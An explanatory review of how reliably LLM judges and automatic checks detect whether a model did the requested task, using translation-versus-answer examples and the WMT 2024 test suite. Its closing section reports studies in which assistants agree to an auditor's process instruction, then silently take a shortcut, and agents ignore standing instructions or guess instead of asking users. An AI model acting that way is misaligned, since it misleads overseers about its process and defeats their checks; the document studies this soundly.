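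Additional reasoning seems to bring little benefit. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), moving from default settings to high reasoning effort changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on judging whether answers were correct and found no effect on accuracy from raising reasoning effort from low to medium.

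Reasoning can also make verdicts less consistent. Lee and colleagues had each judge assess the same outputs five times at a setting that allows random variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of requirements without reasoning and on 14.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning reduced that share from 5.7% to 5.2%.

A majority vote over several runs reduces this random variation. With five votes, GLM-4.6's rank correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484, though nine votes did no better. Qwen3 32B gained only 0.011 from five votes. Voting helps when a judge's mistakes vary between runs, but not when the judge accepts a wrong-task output every time.

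Adding different judge models may not help either if they share weaknesses. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven datasets with graded scores. Some of those labels may be wrong, but agreement among judges is still weaker evidence than it seems. *VERA* replaced a single verdict with three independent ones and a fourth call that combined them. On a set of human preferences, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.6% for Qwen3 8B and rose from 62.8% to 64.2% for Qwen3 14B. On a separate task, this method took about three times as long as a single verdict.

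### What a judge's score measures

Researchers usually validate judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) calls this *convergent validity*, a social science term for agreement with an accepted measure of the same thing. The paper argues that a measure also needs *discriminant validity*, meaning that it doesn't simply track some other quality. A score for instruction-following that rises whenever the writing improves would lack discriminant validity, even if it correlated well with human ratings on ordinary outputs.

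Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and sometimes apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Researchers can add to the confusion by not giving the judge the same definitions as the human raters. SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries, gave its raters a written definition of fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that tested LLM judges on this set, and found that only one used that definition and another gave the judge no definition at all. If the judge and the raters then disagree, it is hard to know whether the judge assessed fluency badly or used a different definition of it.

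Human ratings can be unreliable, so matching them doesn't prove that a judge is right. This is less of a concern for LLMBar, which kept only pairs in which one output is objectively better. Its adversarial pairs set a polished output against one that follows the instruction, so LLMBar in effect tests discriminant validity, which here means whether a judge can tell instruction-following from polish.

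The Neighbor set would also allow a stricter test that keeps the response the same and changes the instruction, similar to the test that keeps a translation the same and changes its source. A judge could score the explanation of the cube formula once for the request to explain the method and once for the request to calculate a number. For translation, the judge could score the Canberra sentence under "Answer this question in German" and then under "Translate this question into German".

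High average accuracy also reveals little about which mistakes a judge makes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of 600 answers to difficult questions, the judges also received the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the judges' own verdicts determined the reference label whenever at least 90% of them agreed. The judges differed much more in leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting a wrong answer. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1.

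Suppose two judges each make 21 mistakes on 600 outputs, so both are 96.5% accurate. One accepts 5 bad outputs and rejects 16 good ones, while the other accepts 17 bad outputs and rejects 4 good ones. This difference in leniency is about as large as the biggest one between models. The first judge is better at keeping wrong-task outputs from reaching users, but identifying it would require human labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge had explicitly validated it against human judgement.

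## What a check of task fidelity has to detect

A check of task fidelity tests whether an output does the requested task and follows its instructions. If a user wants "What is the capital of Australia?" translated into German, the check has to confirm that the output is a translation, is in German, and is still the same question. It also has to test each added instruction separately, because an output can follow one and break another.

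In linguistics, a sentence's *speech act* is what it does, such as asking, ordering or asserting. A translation normally preserves the speech act, so a question stays a question and "List five uses for vinegar" stays a request. The grammar may change, and a translator may reasonably turn the question "Could you open the window?" into a polite command. But the output has to perform the same act with the same content. "Meinen Sie die heutige Hauptstadt?" ("Do you mean the present capital?") is a German question about a capital, but it asks the user for clarification instead of translating.

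The verdict also has to be independent of polish, so correcting an output's grammar should never change it.

A check also can't rely on an output's own label. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) describes a model that was asked to translate a short Chinese sentence about a great scientist into English. Under the heading "Final Translation", the model instead wrote a sentence about how theories and models explain phenomena. A program that looked only for the heading would have accepted this output.

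One simple test is to compare a model's output with and without the added instructions. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that the wording of translations by Tower-7B, an LLM built for translation, hardly varied with the guidelines in the prompt, which suggests that the model was ignoring them. Unchanged output doesn't prove a violation, because the model's usual style may already comply, but it helps identify which instructions need a closer check.

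### The checks in the 2024 test suite

Miceli-Barone and Sun combined several checks in their test suite for the 2024 WMT competition. The suite covers 11 language pairs and uses questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to test whether models answer factual questions truthfully. GPT-4o wrote a reference translation of each question and translated TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect sample answers to serve as reference answers.

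Two of the checks need no reference. One is the question-mark test, which here allows for closing quotation marks and the Chinese form of the mark. The other uses OpenLID, a language identifier, to test whether the output is in the requested language.

Another check measures whether the output is closer to a translation or to an answer. A program computes the output's BLEU scores against the reference translation and the reference answers, and the output passes if its translation score is higher. The researchers repeated this with chrF++. In the last check, the small GPT-4o judge labels the output as a translation, an answer or other.

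The suite includes an ordinary condition, in which the source is just the question. These are the average results, with four kinds of system weighted equally:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Ends in a question mark | 94% |
| Is in the requested language | 98% |
| Closer to the translation than to the answers, by BLEU | 66% |
| Closer to the translation than to the answers, by chrF++ | 89% |
| Judge's label is "translation" | 85% |
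| Judge's label is "answer" | 6% |

The remaining 9% of the judge's labels were "other". Competition entries that were not LLMs lowered the averages. The judge accepted only 62% of their outputs as translations, compared with 91 to 93% for the LLMs and the online services.

Failures are more common when the source text contains a competing instruction. But the ordinary condition is better for studying the checks, because most of the outputs are real translations and a good check should accept them. The BLEU comparison is very poor by that standard, since it rejects a third of all outputs.

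### Why the BLEU comparison is so weak

The rejections are concentrated in translation into Japanese and Chinese. These are averages over the systems in each language pair, then over the pairs:

| Language pairs | Pass by BLEU | Pass by chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairs into Japanese or Chinese | 8% | 81% |
| The other eight pairs | 87% | 91% |

The likely cause is how sacreBLEU, a standard program for scoring translations, splits text into words. Miceli-Barone and Sun used it to compute BLEU and don't mention changing its default settings, which split text at spaces and punctuation. Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a whole sentence can count as one word. BLEU then finds a match only if the output is identical to the reference. Otherwise the output scores zero against both the translation and the answers, and this tie counts as a failure because the check requires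 a higher score against the translation.

The systems' overall scores fit this explanation. Claude 3's translations into Japanese scored only 1.9 on BLEU but 53.5 on chrF++, which mainly compares characters and so can find partial matches without word boundaries. sacreBLEU's special tokenizers for Japanese and Chinese would probably have fixed most of the problem.

The comparison has another weakness, which affects every language. Each question has one reference translation but several reference answers. TruthfulQA's answers often repeat words from the question, so a correct translation can match fragments of several of them. If it also uses different words from the reference translation, it may score higher against the answers. Using the same number of reference translations and answers would make the comparison fairer.

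### How each check fails alone

The Australian question shows what the simpler checks can detect. In this table, the reference translation is "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?" and the reference answer is the Canberra sentence. The last column counts the words each output shares with these references, ignoring capitalization.

| Output | Ends in "?" | In German | Words shared with translation / answer |
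|---|---|---|---|
| "Welches ist der Hauptstadt in Australien?" | yes | yes | 3 / 3 |
| "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra." | no | yes | 5 / 6 |
| "Wat is de hoofdstad van Australië?" | yes | no | 0 / 0 |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | yes | no | 0 / 0 |
| "Meinen Sie die heutige Hauptstadt?" | yes | yes | 2 / 2 |

The question-mark test catches only the answer, and language identification catches only the Dutch and English outputs. The request for clarification passes both tests. The word count ties on every output except the answer, so it can't separate the clumsy translation, the only output that did the right task, from the other three failures.

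Sun and Miceli-Barone, who introduced the question-mark test, warned that a failed translation might still pass it. Llama 2 repeated questions in English, and these outputs passed despite BLEU scores below 10. The test also works only if every source ends with a question and the program checks for the target language's question mark. Arabic has a mirrored question mark, and the Greek one looks like a semicolon. Orders and statements have no equally convenient mark to check for.

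Several systems in the WMT suite produced similar conflicts in the ordinary condition. CycleL, Dubformer and TSU-HITs were competition entries.

| System | BLEU | Ends in "?" | Right language | Closer to translation, by chrF++ | Judge: "translation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleL, English to Russian | 1.7 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 76.4% | 3.2% |
| Dubformer, English to Russian | 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
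| TSU-HITs, English to Spanish | 24.9 | 22.8% | 98.9% | 86.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4, Japanese to Chinese | 15.5 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 85.3% | 55.8% |

CycleL's outputs were in Russian and nearly always ended in a question mark, but the judge accepted almost none of them as translations, and the BLEU score of 1.7 supports that judgment. Most of these outputs still passed the chrF++ comparison, which only requires an output to be slightly closer to the reference translation than to the answers, even if it is far from both. Requiring a minimum score against the reference translation would reject many of them.

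Almost all of Dubformer's outputs ended in a question mark, but none was in Russian. For TSU-HITs, the judge labelled 94.0% of outputs as translations, but only 22.8% ended in a question mark, so at least 71% were apparently translations that the question-mark test would reject.

The judge is the most flexible of these checks, but it seems to have made systematic mistakes. It labelled 34.1% of GPT-4's translations from Japanese into Chinese as answers, but 99.9% of all the translations ended in a question mark, so nearly all of those labelled as answers did too. Few answers end in a question mark, so most of these labels are probably wrong. Other systems show the same pattern. On average, the judge labelled 32% of outputs as answers for Japanese to Chinese and 15% for Czech to Ukrainian, but only about 2% for the nine pairs with an English source. Most of the 6% in the overall results therefore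 comes from two language pairs, and at least some of it is judge error.

Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that none of their measures, including the judge, could always identify whether an output was a translation, an answer or something else. They did not have people check the outputs, so the suite can show where checks disagree but not which one is correct.

Combining checks helps only if the combined score still reveals the failures they are meant to detect. Miceli-Barone and Sun averaged their indicators of failure into one number. When they added a simple competing instruction to the source, this average rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, while the share of outputs that the judge labelled as answers rose from 6% to 27%. Some of the indicators were weak or moved in the wrong direction, so averaging them hid most of the change.

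A *gate* scores an output zero if it fails any check, as IFMTBench does by multiplying its hard scores. This would stop CycleL from getting credit for its question marks. But a gate also rejects a good output whenever any one check wrongly fails it. If six checks each reject 2% of good outputs, independently of one another, the gate rejects 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, of them. A gate that included the question-mark test would reject at least 77% of TSU-HITs's Spanish outputs.

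Automatic zeros therefore make sense only for checks that are rarely wrong, such as a program that tests whether a JSON file is valid. When any other check fails, the output can be examined more closely. For example, if a German output ends in a question mark but the judge calls it an answer, it is a good candidate for human review, because one of the two checks must be wrong.

### When failures are rare

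Even a check that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms if few outputs are for the wrong task. Whether it does also depends on its *sensitivity*, the share of wrong-task outputs that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of right-task outputs that it does not flag.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs do the wrong task, and a check flags 95% of those and passes 95% of the rest. It flags 95 of the 100 wrong-task outputs, but also 495 of the 9,900 right-task outputs. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, or about one in six.

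In general, if *π* is the share of outputs that do the wrong task, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

share of alarms that are right = *sπ* ÷ (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

The same check gives very different results at different failure rates:

| Wrong-task outputs | Outputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 8% | 12.2% | 62% |
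| 50% | 50.0% | 95% |

The last row is typical of a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, which makes the check look far more dependable than it would be in ordinary use. A rate of 8% is realistic for some small models. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate user-generated text when the prompt included guidelines, probably because they required preserving profanity.

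When failures are rare, improving specificity helps much more than improving sensitivity. In the example where 1% of outputs perform the wrong task, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 16.1% to 16.8%. Raising specificity to 99.5% instead would bring it to 66%.

A second check on the flagged outputs can also reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first check and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would leave 115 alarms, about 90 of them correct. Two LLM judges are unlikely to be that independent, since judges tend to share weaknesses. But a person could review all 590 flagged outputs, which is much less work than reading 10,000, even though most of the alarms are false.

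Using the original check as a gate would do most scores more harm than good, because it would set 495 usable translations to zero to remove 95 bad outputs. This might not matter for comparing systems if every system lost the same share of good translations, but TSU-HITs's missing question marks show that one system can trigger far more false alarms than another.

False alarms also distort the estimated failure rate. In the example, a developer who simply counted the alarms would report that 5.9% of outputs did the wrong task, almost six times the true figure. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, a judge's raw rate tends to be too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *p* is the share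 of outputs flagged, then:

estimated true rate = (*p* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.01, which is correct. But it needs accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, which researchers usually estimate by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. If the true specificity were 94% but researchers assumed 95%, the estimate would be 2.1%, about double the true rate. If the true specificity were 96%, the estimate would be slightly negative.

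Estimating a check's specificity and sensitivity precisely takes many human labels when only about 1% of outputs perform the wrong task. With 200 labeled right-task outputs, the standard error of a 95% specificity is about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate. Reducing it to half a point takes about 1,900 such outputs. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about ten wrong-task outputs.

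A judge can also report far too few failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for AI agents that handle transactions in multi-turn conversations, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If a judge had a sensitivity of 0.2 and never raised a false alarm, a reported failure rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. This correction doesn't work for one of the paper's datasets, where the judge reported no defects, and the paper concludes that the true rate there can't be bounded without independent human data.

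### A test with paired outputs

A challenge set avoids the shortage of failures because researchers write the failures themselves. The most informative kind would pair, for each source, a poorly written output that does the requested task with a fluent output that does a different one. A metric that mainly rewards good writing would then score the wrong output higher.

For the Australian question, the clumsy translation is a suitable right-task output, because a German reader would still understand it. The wrong-task outputs should cover each type of failure separately. ROUGE-1 gives the clumsy translation 0.50 and the alternatives these scores:

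| Type of failure | Wrong-task output | ROUGE-1 | Clumsy translation wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a full sentence | "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra." | 0.83 | no |
| Short answer | "Canberra." | 0 | yes |
| Related language | "Wat is de hoofdstad van Australië?" | 0 | yes |
| Copied source | "What is the capital of Australia?" | 0 | yes |
| Refusal | "Dabei kann ich Ihnen leider nicht helfen." | 0 | yes |

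The metric ranks four of the five pairs correctly, but it scores the full-sentence answer above the translation. Over several hundred sources, each row would become a *win rate*, the percentage of pairs in which the right-task output scores higher. Reporting the rows separately matters because different metrics miss different types of failure. For example, COMET would probably do worse than ROUGE on related languages, and an average over all the types could make the two look equally good.

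The test also needs separate rows for constraint violations, with the same contrast. If a request specifies "du", the pair could be an awkward translation that uses "du" and an elegant one that uses "Sie". The awkward translation isn't always more useful, since some users would rather correct a pronoun than rewrite a paragraph. The test would show whether the metric detects the violation, not which output every user would prefer.

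Two further sets of pairs would help to explain a low win rate. One reverses the difference in polish, and the other makes both outputs fluent. These are the results for two imaginary metrics, one that responds only to polish and one that responds only to the task:

| Pair | Polish only | Task only |
|---|---|---|
| Poor right-task output, fluent wrong-task output | 0% | 100% |
| Fluent right-task output, fluent wrong-task output | 50% | 100% |
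| Fluent right-task output, poor wrong-task output | 100% | 100% |

A real metric will fall between them. Its win rate on the fluent pairs shows whether it detects the wrong task at all. How much lower its win rate is on the pairs with a poor translation shows how easily it prefers a polished output to one that does the requested task.

The researchers could also make several versions of the right-task output, each with more grammar errors than the last, to find how many it takes before a metric scores an answer above a translation. If one wrong article is enough, the metric can barely detect the failure. If it takes so many errors that a reader can no longer understand the translated question, scoring the answer higher may not be a mistake. Bilingual readers would need to confirm that every right-task output is still usable.

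The outputs in a pair should be of similar length where the type of failure allows it, so that a metric can't do well just by giving longer texts higher scores. The researchers should choose the pairs without looking at any metric's scores, since LLMBar's filtering shows how selection can make one group of judges look unusually bad. They should also report ties separately, which would have made the problem with Japanese and Chinese obvious in the WMT suite's BLEU comparison. With 200 pairs per type of failure, a win rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four points, which is precise enough to expose a serious weakness.

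A high win rate would still not show that a metric works as a pass-or-fail check. Suppose it scores the right-task and wrong-task outputs 0.90 and 0.80 for one source, and 0.70 and 0.60 for another. It ranks the right-task output higher both times, but no single threshold separates the good outputs from the bad ones, because the wrong-task output at 0.80 scores above the right-task output at 0.70. COMET is likely to have the same problem, since its scores also vary with the source text. Researchers should therefore use the same outputs to measure sensitivity for each type of failure, and measure specificity on a large sample of ordinary translations as well as on the deliberately poor ones.

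### When the result looks right

Some instructions concern how a model does a task, and checking the result may not show whether the model followed them. This matters most for *agents*, models that operate software to carry out tasks. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail and Slack. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to her husband's email and reschedule dinner. A standing instruction requires the agent to text him afterwards, asking him to check his email.

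MultiVerse checks separately whether the services end up in the right state, whether the agent's final message to the user is right, and whether the agent followed its instructions. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every applicable check. Among failed attempts at tasks with added instructions, 30.6% passed every check on the state and final message but violated an instruction. A benchmark that checked only the result would have counted these attempts as successes.

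The figure is a share of failed attempts, not of all attempts. The task writers also started with tasks that a strong model could solve, then added instructions intended to make it fail. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents ignore instructions in normal use. It does show that the failure is possible on a large scale even for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

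The instruction check uses an LLM judge and is the only one of MultiVerse's checks that receives the full record of the agent's actions. Human reviewers agreed with the judge's majority verdict in every instruction check they audited, and in 92% of the checks on final messages. But they saw the judge's verdict and explanation while reviewing, which may have made them more likely to agree. The judge also had a specific list of what to check, so the result is consistent with judges being less accurate on more general constraints.

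Agents can also get the right result by luck. In tasks that depended on information only the user had, the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts. Of those attempts, 4.7% still succeeded, usually because a default choice happened to match the expected answer or something in the user's files suggested it. A check of the result can't distinguish a lucky guess from a choice the user confirmed.

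Process instructions, which tell a model what method to use, can be even harder to verify. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each of 50 files individually. The assistant agrees, then processes them all with a single command. Its summary may look the same either way, but the log of its actions shows which method it used.

Shin tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and found that none followed the file-reading instruction under the default conditions. Removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised compliance to about 75%. Compliance also depended heavily on the type of instruction, at 97% for keeping an audit trail but only 4% for masking private information. These are older models and a narrow set of tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models follow process instructions in general.

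Nine people then read only the text of some sessions and tried to identify the ones in which the model had complied. They correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Shin argues that this is unavoidable, citing the *data processing inequality*, a theorem about how information passes from one thing to another. If a rater's judgement *J* depends on the process *P* only through the text *T*, then:

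*I*(*P*; *J*) ≤ *I*(*P*; *T*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that a rater can't learn more about the process than the text contains. Shin's conclusion that the violation is undetectable from text alone follows only if the text contains no information about the process, and often it will contain some. If one file has an unusual error on its last page, a summary that describes the error is evidence that the model read that far. Shin plants errors in the benchmark's files for this reason. Even with such evidence, the auditor needs the log to check whether the model opened that file by itself or together with the other 49.
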